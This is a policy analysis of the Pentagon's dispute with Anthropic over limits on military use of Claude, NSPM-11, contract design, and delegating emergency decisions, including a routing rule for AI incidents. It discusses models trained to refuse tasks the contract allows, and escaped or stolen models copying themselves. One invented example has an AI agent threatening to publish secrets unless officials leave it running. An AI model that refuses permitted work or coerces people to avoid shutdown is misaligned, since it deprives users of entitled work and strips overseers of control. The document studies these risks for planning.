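On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. That law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft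 Henderson dissented, arguing that the second law also requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The fear that a model has been trained to refuse some requests is more plausible than the fear that the company could switch it off, because a refusal requires no action by the company after delivery. There is still little evidence that the military would face such refusals. The majority relied partly on an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, but this appears to be the CDC case, which involved the commercial version of Claude. Testing Claude Gov on the requests that the military expects to make would provide better evidence.

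The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider measures, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By 20 November, the court had not decided on the request and the parties had not settled.

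### The missile question

During the negotiations, Michael reportedly asked Amodei what would happen if missiles were approaching the United States and Claude could help stop them. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, places the exchange in early December 2025 and gives two accounts of Amodei's answer. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company offered to exempt missile defence from its ban on autonomous weapons. An Anthropic spokesman called the first account "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract allowed missile defence.

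The reports differ in other ways too. Albergotti describes hypersonic missiles. A defence official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) described an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January. The official summarised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out." The Republic reports that Michael, on a podcast, described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile.

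Michael also said in a sworn statement that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the two exclusions. The part Lin quotes doesn't mention missiles. She did not decide what Amodei had said, but found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

Officials probably asked the question, since Michael has discussed it publicly and Anthropic disputes only what it answered. That dispute remains unsettled, but both sides could be partly right if Anthropic offered a standing exemption for missile defence and suggested phone calls for other exceptions. The draft contracts could show whether they included the exemption, but not what Amodei said in the meeting.

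Under one version of the answer, a written exemption means the officer doesn't need to contact anyone, but under the other, the officer has 90 seconds to reach someone at Anthropic by phone who has the authority to agree and the clearance to hear the details. An intercontinental missile would take about half an hour to arrive, but the military needs much of that time to confirm the attack and choose a response.

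An exception requested during an attack would probably be useless even if the supplier agreed immediately. Engineers have to connect a model to radar and interceptors and test it long before an attack, and they are unlikely to do this while the contract forbids the use. An officer might ignore the contract in an emergency, since Anthropic can't switch Claude Gov off, but would be relying on a model that nobody had prepared for the job.

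### Three ways to write the contract

Under an **all lawful uses** arrangement, the supplier accepts any use that the law allows. Its main advantage is that public officials, who answer to courts and voters, decide how the military operates. Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, criticised Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) for underestimating the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The arrangement is also simple for the officer on duty, who doesn't need to remember different rules for each company.

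Permitting any lawful use is likely to fail where the law is unclear or out of date. Somebody has to decide whether a use is lawful, and during a crisis that will usually be a government lawyer under pressure to approve it. Permission also doesn't make a model reliable or remove refusals its developer trained into it.

A supplier can permit every use except a few that it lists. This makes sense because the developer often knows best where its model fails. The Pentagon praised Claude while working under Anthropic's two exclusions, which suggests that a short list needn't interfere with ordinary work.

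But the list is hardest to apply to borderline cases. An interceptor that fires at an incoming missile without human approval is an autonomous weapon, although it may kill nobody. If the same system can also shoot down a piloted aircraft, the parties need to say whether doing so counts as "lethal autonomous warfare", because they could otherwise use the phrase for years without discovering that they disagree about what it means.

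**Agreed scenarios with a named contact.** The parties work through specific situations and record what they decide for each. The supplier also names someone who can quickly approve an exception. The parties can then find disagreements while there is time to resolve them, and engineers have a list of uses to prepare the model for. The schedule below is an invented example.

| Situation | Agreed answer | Contact with the supplier |
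|---|---|---|
| Missiles are approaching the country. | The model may help to track and intercept them, subject to the military's own weapons rules. | No call is needed. Officials tell the supplier within a week. |
| A foreign AI agent is attacking the power grid, and officers want the model to help disable its server. | The supplier permits this once the official responsible for cyber operations has approved it. | No call is needed for permission. If the model refuses, a cleared engineer must respond within 15 minutes. |
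| Investigators want to search Americans' location data for a bomber's accomplices. | They may search the records of named suspects with a court order. They may not search the whole population's records. | Anything in between needs the contact's approval. If nobody answers, the answer is no. |
| Officials need a lawful use that nobody foresaw and that isn't excluded. | A department head may approve it for 24 hours if lives are at risk. | Officials tell the contact at once. The supplier may object but can't interrupt the service. |

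The last row matters most, because the real emergency may not match any of the other rows. An unnamed Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception", and the objection is reasonable if officers have to call the contact often. The contact may be asleep or lack the clearance to hear about the operation. Over time, the contact could also gain the veto that the Pentagon feared. The parties can limit these problems by settling common cases in the schedule, appointing a cleared deputy, and stating what happens if nobody answers.

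Scenarios work best as an addition to a general rule, whether that rule permits all lawful uses or lists a few exclusions. Under either rule, officials should test the model on every scenario before relying on it. They need to repeat the tests for each new version of Claude, because Anthropic trains a replacement instead of updating the old model, and the new version may refuse tasks that the old one performed.

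The contract should also cover how the relationship ends. A supplier should be able to leave if it objects to how the government uses its model, but only with enough notice for officials to find a replacement. Amodei offered to help with a transition, and Trump and Hegseth ordered a six-month phase-out. Both suggest terms for such a clause that the two sides could have agreed on before their dispute.

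### NSPM-11 and the May 2026 agreements

NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the requirement covers what a company is able to do, a supplier's promise never to use an off switch may not be enough.

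If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts and subcontracts as far as the law allows. An agency head may make exceptions for up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each one in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. The White House also ordered agencies to change their purchasing rules so they can quickly adopt models from several suppliers.

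Claude Gov already meets much of this requirement, if Lin's findings about the off switch are right. The requirement is harder to meet for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can usually shut them down. It is also unclear whether a refusal trained into the model before delivery counts as a capability to "prevent use". If it does, a supplier might have to remove refusals that protect the government from its own staff's mistakes.

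The clause also complicates the emergency plans that rely on developers to contain their own models. If a company discovers overnight that a military system running its model is following an intruder's instructions, it may need the government's approval to change the model and may be unable to shut it down. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be controllable, so the military should have its own way of stopping them, but the public text doesn't specify who can approve an urgent repair. A playbook entry should name that official and a deputy.

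In May 2026, before Trump signed NSPM-11, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* calls them some of the world's leading AI companies but does not name them or give the terms. Anthropic was probably not among them, since the Pentagon was removing Claude at the time. The agreements probably allow all lawful uses, because Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract and officials said in February that other leading companies had accepted those terms for unclassified work.

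With eight suppliers, no single company can leave the Pentagon without AI. But the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which suggests that changing models can be slow. A second model is a useful backup in an emergency only if it already runs on the same network and staff have tested it on the same tasks. If both models depend on one data centre, a single strike could stop them both.

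### What critics say is unresolved

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that NSPM-11 settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, he lists the developer, the executive, the courts and Congress as candidates, and says that Congress should set the limits in law. A law would give every supplier the same rule, which a new president would find harder to change. Congress is unlikely to write rules detailed enough for the missile question, though, so agencies and suppliers would still need to agree on scenarios.

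Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He doubts that people will trust this administration to follow its own accountability language, and asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology. The government still seems to want that technology. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was defending its designation of Anthropic in court, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model.

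In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the concern matters for planning. The Pentagon complained, among other things, that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, apparently the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but the Pentagon still held the question against the company. Other suppliers may now hesitate to raise doubts about what their models can do, leaving officials to discover problems during an operation.

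## Which decisions are delegated and which are kept for the president

Even when a supplier permits a use, someone in government has to order it. An order from the president may come too late to help, but a duty officer acting alone could start a conflict that no elected leader chose.

### A test for delegation

A short calculation helps compare these dangers. *H* is the harm the country suffers if nobody acts in time, and *p* is the chance that this harm happens before the leader can answer. *C* is the harm done by a wrong action, such as an attack on the wrong country's network. The delegate orders wrong actions at rate *d*, and the leader at rate *l*.

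If the leader keeps the decision, the expected loss is *p* × *H* from delay plus *l* × *C* from the leader's own mistakes. If the decision belongs to a delegate who can always act in time, the expected loss is *d* × *C*. Delegating is therefore better when:

*p* × *H* > (*d* − *l*) × *C*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.6, *H* is 100 and the delegate errs five percentage points more often than the leader, so *d* − *l* is 0.05. If the leader keeps the decision, delay adds 60 in harm. If a wrong action does 500 in harm, delegating adds 25 in harm from mistakes, so the delegate should decide. At 5,000, delegating adds 250, so the leader should decide.

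The two options are equal when a wrong action causes a harm of 1,200. If the harm is 5,000, the leader should keep the decision even if the answer is certain to come too late, because the delay causes a harm of 100, while delegating adds 250 in expected harm from mistakes. To delegate such a decision, a government would have to reduce the gap in error rates from 5 percentage points to less than 1.2, for example by demanding better evidence before the delegate may act.

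A delegate can also be a better judge than the president. A network engineer, for example, is probably better at judging whether traffic leaving a data centre is normal, and should make that judgement even when there is plenty of time to consult the president. The president is more likely to know what else an action might disturb, such as a secret negotiation with the country that owns the server.

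The test omits legitimacy, because it treats a mistaken attack as equally bad whoever ordered it, although voters can remove a president but not a colonel. It also covers only one decision at a time, while a standing delegation lasts for years and may cover several people. If seven commanders each had a 1 per cent chance of misusing their authority in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 7 per cent. An opponent can also change the test's inputs by jamming the leader's communications.

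The formula also counts the leader's mistakes in full, even though a leader who answers too late can't order a wrong action. Correcting this would reverse the first result only if the leader erred more than about 12 per cent of the time. It would not change the second result.

### Nuclear weapons under Eisenhower

According to *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* (2024), an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, President Eisenhower gave seven military officials the authority to launch nuclear weapons. He first authorised their use in 1956, for air defence against Soviet bombers, and approved a broader authorisation in 1957. The commanders could act only if an attack left no time for the president or his successor to decide.

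The chance of delay was high, because a surprise attack on Washington could kill the president or cut him off from his forces. The harm from delay was also very large, since an enemy who could prevent retaliation by killing one man would have less reason to fear it. When *H* and *C* are both enormous, the result depends on their ratio. If a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as a failure to respond, and *p* is again 0.6, delegating makes sense only if the commanders err less than six percentage points more often than the president. Nobody could measure this difference in error rates, because no commander had faced such a decision.

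Eisenhower himself worried that someone down the chain of command would do something foolish. In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a commander who faced a large Soviet military action and couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy kept the delegation, but in 1962 he ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, which made an unauthorised launch harder.

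The worst known flaw was in the instructions themselves. In 1968, President Johnson's advisers told him that if he was dead or missing during an attack, the standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was accidental or conventional. Johnson changed the orders that October. Until then, a commander who followed the orders perfectly could have destroyed a country that had nothing to do with the attack. The delegate's error rate therefore has to include mistakes by the people who write the plan.

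Secrecy also kept voters from judging the arrangement. In the 1964 election, Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, proposed letting NATO's commander decide whether to use battlefield nuclear weapons. Johnson told voters that only the president could make such a decision, although he had renewed the secret delegation earlier that year.

In Britain, each new prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, who open it only if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister can order retaliation, forbid it or leave the choice to the commander. This lets a leader decide personally even if nobody can reach them later, but they must decide without knowing who will attack or why. This approach would suit an AI emergency only if the right response didn't depend on such details.

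### Cyber operations since 2012

President Obama kept most of the risky cyber decisions for himself. He signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012, and the Guardian published a leaked copy the following June. Under PPD-20, the president had to approve any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. But the defence secretary could act without this approval to stop an imminent or continuing attack if there was no time to ask the president.

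Military officials remember PPD-20 mainly for its delays. In *National Security Decision-Making in the Age of Technology*, Corn, a former chief lawyer at US Cyber Command, says that deliberations took months to years. He quotes Brigadier General Alexus Grynkewich of the Joint Staff, who said each proposal had to pass through the policy coordination committee, the deputies and the principals, so "anyone could stop the process at any point".

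Trump replaced PPD-20 in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The text is classified, but the Pentagon's general counsel has said publicly that it provides for delegating "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military cyber operations. The official who receives the authority also runs the consultation with other departments, which the NSC staff used to run. Other departments can still object, but they no longer control the timetable.

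Cyber Command became much more active after the change. During the 2018 midterm elections, it acted against Russian interference, reportedly by cutting off a Russian company's internet access because the company ran fake social media accounts. Corn reports that Cyber Command has since acknowledged dozens of operations against foreign cyber and influence threats, and concludes that NSPM-13 has made responses more agile.

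The number of operations Cyber Command carried out doesn't show whether the country became safer. Corn's own examples of poor American cyber security include the SolarWinds breach, the hacking of Microsoft's Exchange email servers and the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack. All three became public more than two years after Trump signed NSPM-13. Corn doesn't blame any single cause for them. Most of the weaknesses were in private companies' networks, and permission to attack foreign hackers does little to fix those.

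The effect of NSPM-13 is also hard to separate from that of a law passed in the same month. Departments had argued for years over whether the Pentagon's secret cyber operations counted as covert action, which by long-standing policy only the CIA conducts. Congress settled this in the defence law for 2019 by defining the operations as traditional military activity. Its negotiators complained that the executive branch had "squandered years in interagency deliberations". Some of the delay that officials blamed on presidential control may therefore have come from unclear law. In that case, a delegate who followed legal advice would have faced the same delay.

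President Biden revised NSPM-13 in 2022 but reportedly left most of the Pentagon's authority in place. This is some evidence that the delegation worked, since he had reversed other Trump policies, including those on drone strikes.

PPD-20 was slow partly because too many people other than the president could stop a proposal. A government could also fix this by sending disagreements to the president sooner, and the president would still control the most dangerous operations.

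### The 2013 drone-strike guidance

Obama tried something like this for strikes on suspected terrorists. His Presidential Policy Guidance of 22 May 2013 covered strikes in places where the United States was not openly at war, such as Yemen and Somalia. Officials had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure civilians.

The president approved the overall plan for operating in a country. The head of the department that wanted to act could usually approve individual targets if the other principals agreed. The case went to the president if they didn't agree and the department still wanted to proceed, or if the target was an American.

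This routing rule uses disagreement as a sign that a case is difficult. Cases the principals agree on don't go to the president, and a dissenting department can't block a strike indefinitely by withholding its consent. But agreement is weak evidence that a decision is right if every principal relies on the same intelligence. Officials may also avoid objecting because they don't want to trouble the president, or because a colleague will remember the objection when they need that colleague's support on something else.

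In January 2015, a strike in Pakistan killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Officials hadn't known they were there. Obama later said that, based on an initial assessment, the operation was fully consistent with the government's guidelines. Sending more cases to him wouldn't have helped, because he had no better information than his officials about who was in the building.

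Later presidents have repeatedly moved the decision up and down:

- In 2017, Trump replaced the guidance with rules under which commanders could approve strikes themselves within a broad plan for each country.
- In January 2021, Biden temporarily required White House approval for strikes outside war zones. His permanent rules of October 2022 required the president to approve most people before they went on the list of targets.
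- In early 2025, Trump again loosened the limits and let commanders authorise more strikes, according to CBS News.

The public figures don't show which system worked best. In 2016, the government estimated that 473 strikes outside war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 civilians, while independent groups counted many more. That estimate covers years before and after the 2013 guidance, and the number of strikes in Pakistan had already been falling since 2010. The changes show that each president decided how much risk to accept when delegating decisions, and that none could bind his successor.

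### The case for delegation and the case for central control

Corn's best argument for delegation is that giving one official the authority to decide makes someone accountable for not acting. When a committee delays a proposal until the opportunity passes, it has in effect rejected the proposal, but no member has to defend that decision. Corn wants leaders to set the aim centrally and let the best-placed official carry it out, with a process that keeps that official informed without giving others a veto.

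Faster weapons strengthen this argument. Corn points out that people may be too slow to fight swarms of drones, and that the White House can't manage each engagement. He expects the same problem with cyber attacks by software that finds and exploits weaknesses without human help. In such cases *p* is close to 1, because even an attentive president can't answer in seconds.

*(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* describes several drawbacks of delegation. It can make it unclear who is accountable for a grave decision. The delegate may not do what the president intended, and lower officials tend to be less aware of how an action affects the rest of foreign policy. If the authority goes below the defence secretary, control of war also passes from civilians to the military.

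The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows what can happen when a delegate has to act quickly. Three days after a bombing at the airport killed 13 American service members, military commanders authorised a strike on a car they believed was carrying explosives for another attack. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A president looking at the same video would probably have made the same mistake, but someone further from the operation might have asked what else could explain the driver's behaviour and whether there was time to check.

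This and the hostage deaths in Pakistan suggest that central control does little to correct factual errors. It is more useful when officials know the facts and have to weigh very different consequences. In an AI emergency, people who can inspect the servers should therefore determine whether a model is still copying itself. The decision whether to disable servers in a country with which the government is negotiating should go to someone responsible for both the negotiations and the servers.

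### What the law allows

American law makes delegation fairly easy. Under section 301 of title 3 of the US Code, the president can delegate functions that a statute assigns to him. The delegate can be the head of a department or agency, or another official whose appointment needs the Senate's approval. The president must put the delegation in writing and publish it in the Federal Register, and he remains responsible for what the delegate does. He can attach conditions or withdraw the authority at any time.

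The president can't use section 301 to give a power directly to most duty officers, because their posts don't require Senate approval, but a department head who receives the power may be able to pass it on to them. Courts usually presume that an official can delegate to a subordinate unless Congress intended otherwise, but in 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to extend that presumption to outside parties. A department would therefore take a legal risk by letting an AI company exercise a government power. An AI system is not an official either, so its output should count as advice or as the action of the person who authorised its use.

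Presidents have also delegated under their own constitutional authority as commander in chief, sometimes in secret. Congress often gives them broad discretion. In 2002, as *Delegating War Powers* (2024) notes, Congress authorised the president to use force against Iraq "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate". Such wording leaves the decision to the president but doesn't specify which parts of it he must make himself.

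Congress can require by statute that the president make a decision personally, as it did with covert action. The president must find that an operation is necessary, normally in writing. If there is no time to write the finding first, officials must record his decision when he makes it and prepare the written finding within 48 hours. Congress could do the same for an AI power, requiring the president's personal decision but allowing the written finding to follow when time is short.

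It is less clear how far Congress can restrict military delegations. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* finds that presidents have sometimes resisted even seemingly reasonable limits on delegating decisions that could lead to armed conflict. It also finds that Congress, and sometimes the president, doesn't know about every delegation, and suggests ways to disclose them. The defence law for 2020 already requires the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees within 15 days when the president delegates authority over military cyber operations to the defence secretary. Congress could require the same notice for operations that use AI.

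Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's plan for a new Autonomous Warfare Command may lead to a dispute over delegation. The command would lead the military's use of drones and robots, and a unified command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a memo of 30 November in which the project's leaders wrote that if no legislation comes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The word "available" limits this to powers Hegseth already has, and he can't create the ones he has asked Congress for.

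For each action in a playbook, planners should record who has the legal power to take it and whether a signed delegation exists. For example, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives its powers to the president, who usually delegates them to the treasury secretary after declaring an emergency. If officials want to freeze a foreign group's access to American cloud services within an hour, they need to draft the declaration and the delegation beforehand.

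### Nuclear decisions and AI

The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress also included a statement of policy, with no penalty attached, in the defence law for 2025, declaring that AI shouldn't compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions.

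The public text of NSPM-11, Trump's 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Congress may set a stricter rule. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June 2026. The bill would prohibit using AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

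This would stop officials from handing the decision to a machine, but the president could still make it on a machine's advice. Suppose an AI system reports with 98 per cent confidence that missiles are on their way, and the president has ten minutes. The president would make the final choice, but might rely almost entirely on the AI's report. The 2022 promise also covered actions that inform the president. The committee didn't adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban the use of AI in choosing nuclear targets either.

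### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

For other weapons, the Pentagon decides without involving the president whether a machine may select targets. The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

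The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before the military starts to develop it. A similar group reviews it again before troops receive it. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need. After senior officials approve a type of weapon, commanders decide when to use it.

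Several kinds of system don't need the senior review, including supervised weapons that protect a base or ship from attacks too fast for people to handle. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the 2012 version of the directive also exempts cyber weapons. It adds that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The cyber exemption is a significant gap for AI planning, because an AI agent that attacks foreign networks may be the first autonomous weapon a government wants to use in an emergency.

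It is hard to tell how well the review works. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version, the Pentagon said that it had not yet required any weapon to undergo a review. By August 2023, the process had started, according to an official who wouldn't discuss it further (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The early lack of reviews could mean that developers avoided autonomous weapons or designed weapons to fit the exemptions.

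Whenever one of these weapons uses force, the people in charge of it must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase quoted in Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The directive doesn't say how much judgment is appropriate. This flexibility is useful, since a missile interceptor needs a different level of supervision from a drone searching for people in a city. But it also lets two commanders supervise the same weapon very differently and both claim to follow the rule.

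### The revision ordered in June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

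The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without disclosing the change publicly, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported two months later. The new text describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today a person starts the action. A Pentagon official, describing current practice, told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can therefore be true, but planners should still check whether a new directive would let AI initiate actions or keep the current practice.

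The revision also has to define what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Otherwise, a drone that waits for a human order might avoid the review, even though the human is only passing on a target that software chose.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it wouldn't apply to urgent defence. The group argues that operators otherwise approve whatever the system recommends. Five seconds is enough to stop an attack that looks obviously wrong, but probably not to find out whether a building is a barracks or a school. But a fixed minimum is easy to check, and checking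 would reveal systems that give people no time at all.

The group also points out that autonomy is most useful when an enemy has cut communications, which is when nobody can call the weapon back. In the delegation test, this means *p* and *d* rise together. While the weapon is out of contact, letting it defend itself or return home is much less risky than letting it look for new targets.

The Senate committee's bill would turn the existing review into law and add requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses. The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its bill in July, but the full Senate had not taken up its own by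 17 November, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The Senate's AI rules would then have a good chance of returning, because they largely follow a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee.

### The 2024 framework's prohibited and high-impact uses

The framework that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, also listed AI uses that no official could approve. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on someone's immigration status. They also could not remove humans from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. Some bans were conditional. For example, agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only after rigorous testing and with trained people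 responsible for the estimate.

Agencies could approve the high-impact uses with safeguards. These uses included identifying people by their faces or other physical features for military action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and releasing malware that AI could rewrite without human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive some safeguards if they would seriously hinder a critical operation.

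If a use of AI is prohibited, an officer doesn't have to resist pressure during a crisis, and if it is labeled high-impact, the agency must do more work before the crisis begins. Neither the list of prohibited uses nor the list of high-impact uses specified which high-impact uses needed the president's approval, so a rule for sending cases to the president would still have been necessary.

When Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, he also rescinded its "associated guidance". The White House didn't name the framework, but it is hard to see what else the phrase would cover. Trump ordered a new policy on the use of AI in national security systems within 90 days, and told its drafters to keep it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules have their own high-impact category, so a similar list may return.

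Nguyen and Horowitz note that Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, for now leaves accountability with the chain of command instead of outside regulators. The memorandum defines that chain as a "succession of individuals", which implies that an AI system can't be part of it. A person must therefore be responsible for each order, but the public text doesn't specify how much an AI system may do between one person's order and the next.

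### A routing rule

A government can turn the delegation test into a rule that doesn't require numbers. Some features of a case suggest that a wrong action would be very harmful, and others suggest that a delegate is more likely to make the wrong decision. Under the rule proposed here, a case goes to the president if any row of the table applies.

| Reason to send it up | How the duty officer can tell | Invented example |
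|---|---|---|
| The action is irreversible. | Nobody could restore the earlier situation within a few days. | Destroying a data centre that runs an escaped model |
| It could escalate a conflict. | It affects another country's territory, forces or government networks. | Disabling a foreign ministry's server that an AI agent is using |
| Its legality is doubtful. | The lawyer on duty can't name the authority for it, or departments' lawyers disagree. | Ordering a company to delete a model it owns |
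| The situation is novel. | No playbook entry fits, or the facts contradict an assumption in the entry. | An AI agent threatens to publish secrets unless officials leave it running |
| Officials disagree. | A department with responsibility for the matter objects in writing. | One department wants to seize a hospital's servers and another wants to keep them running |

The official named in the playbook decides everything else. That official applies the table to each action, not to the event as a whole. For example, when someone is stealing model weights, the official can disconnect the servers under the playbook, but a proposal to break into the thief's computer must go to the president. Severity alone isn't a reason to send a case to the president, because a serious emergency may have an obvious and reversible first step.

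The president can approve exceptions in advance. Shooting down a missile is irreversible, but the military can't wait for the president to decide, and wasting an interceptor does far less harm than losing a city. The president could also permit certain cyber operations abroad in advance, as NSPM-13 apparently allows. Each exception should name the delegate, the permitted action and the evidence required. The danger to anyone other than the target also has to be small. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, so even exceptions for defensive actions should require a way to recognise friendly and civilian planes.

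The rule for sending legally doubtful actions to the president needs careful wording, because the president's approval can't make an unlawful action lawful. If lawyers agree that an action is illegal, officials should reject it without sending it to the president. If the lawyers disagree, the president should see the case, along with any lawful alternative. The president can also ask Congress for the missing authority.

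A department's written objection should send a case to the president without stopping steps that are already permitted and reversible. This keeps the useful part of the 2013 drone-strike guidance and avoids the problem with PPD-20, which let a department get its way by delaying. The objecting department should have to state what it would do instead, because without an alternative the president has little to decide.

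In a similar procedure for approving defences against drones, the Pentagon already treats an official's silence as a reason to escalate. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the announcement of the policy. Every barrier to approval must have an owner, a timeline and a route for escalation, and anyone who refuses a request must record the reason. If an official doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the defence secretary's office. The policy covers the approval of equipment, not its use in combat, and an AI emergency would need limits of minutes or hours.

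A named official, with a deputy, should decide whether a case meets the rule. An AI system can suggest an answer, but it shouldn't be able to keep a case from the president, because a system that has misunderstood an event may also classify it as routine. If officials are unsure, they should send the case up and continue with the reversible steps.

A new president should also receive a complete list of existing delegations and sign or cancel each one within a fixed period, such as 60 days. Any left undecided should lapse, except for urgent defensive powers, which need a temporary extension so that the country isn't left unprotected. The review should include the instructions behind each delegation, since Johnson could have signed a list without learning that his standing orders included an attack on China.

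## Getting a hard case to the leader in time

A case that the routing rule sends to the leader has to arrive while there is still something to decide. The case goes through seven stages before anyone can act. Someone detects the problem, tells the government and confirms it. Officials then join a call and prepare options, the leader decides, and the order goes to the people who will carry it out.

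The decision may be the shortest step in handling a hard case. On 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to attack an airliner in "about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing", as his chief of staff put it to the 9/11 Commission. But the fighter pilots over Washington never received the order.

### A time budget

Planners can set a time limit for each stage by working backwards from the moment when the action stops being useful. Suppose a thief copies an AI model to a rented server abroad and will probably move it six hours after the theft begins. A cyber team needs 90 minutes to disable the server. If planners keep 30 minutes in reserve, the seven stages can take four hours in total. The figures below are invented.

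| Stage | Limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 minutes | Nobody notices at the time. When the logs show when the theft began, officials shorten the later stages. |
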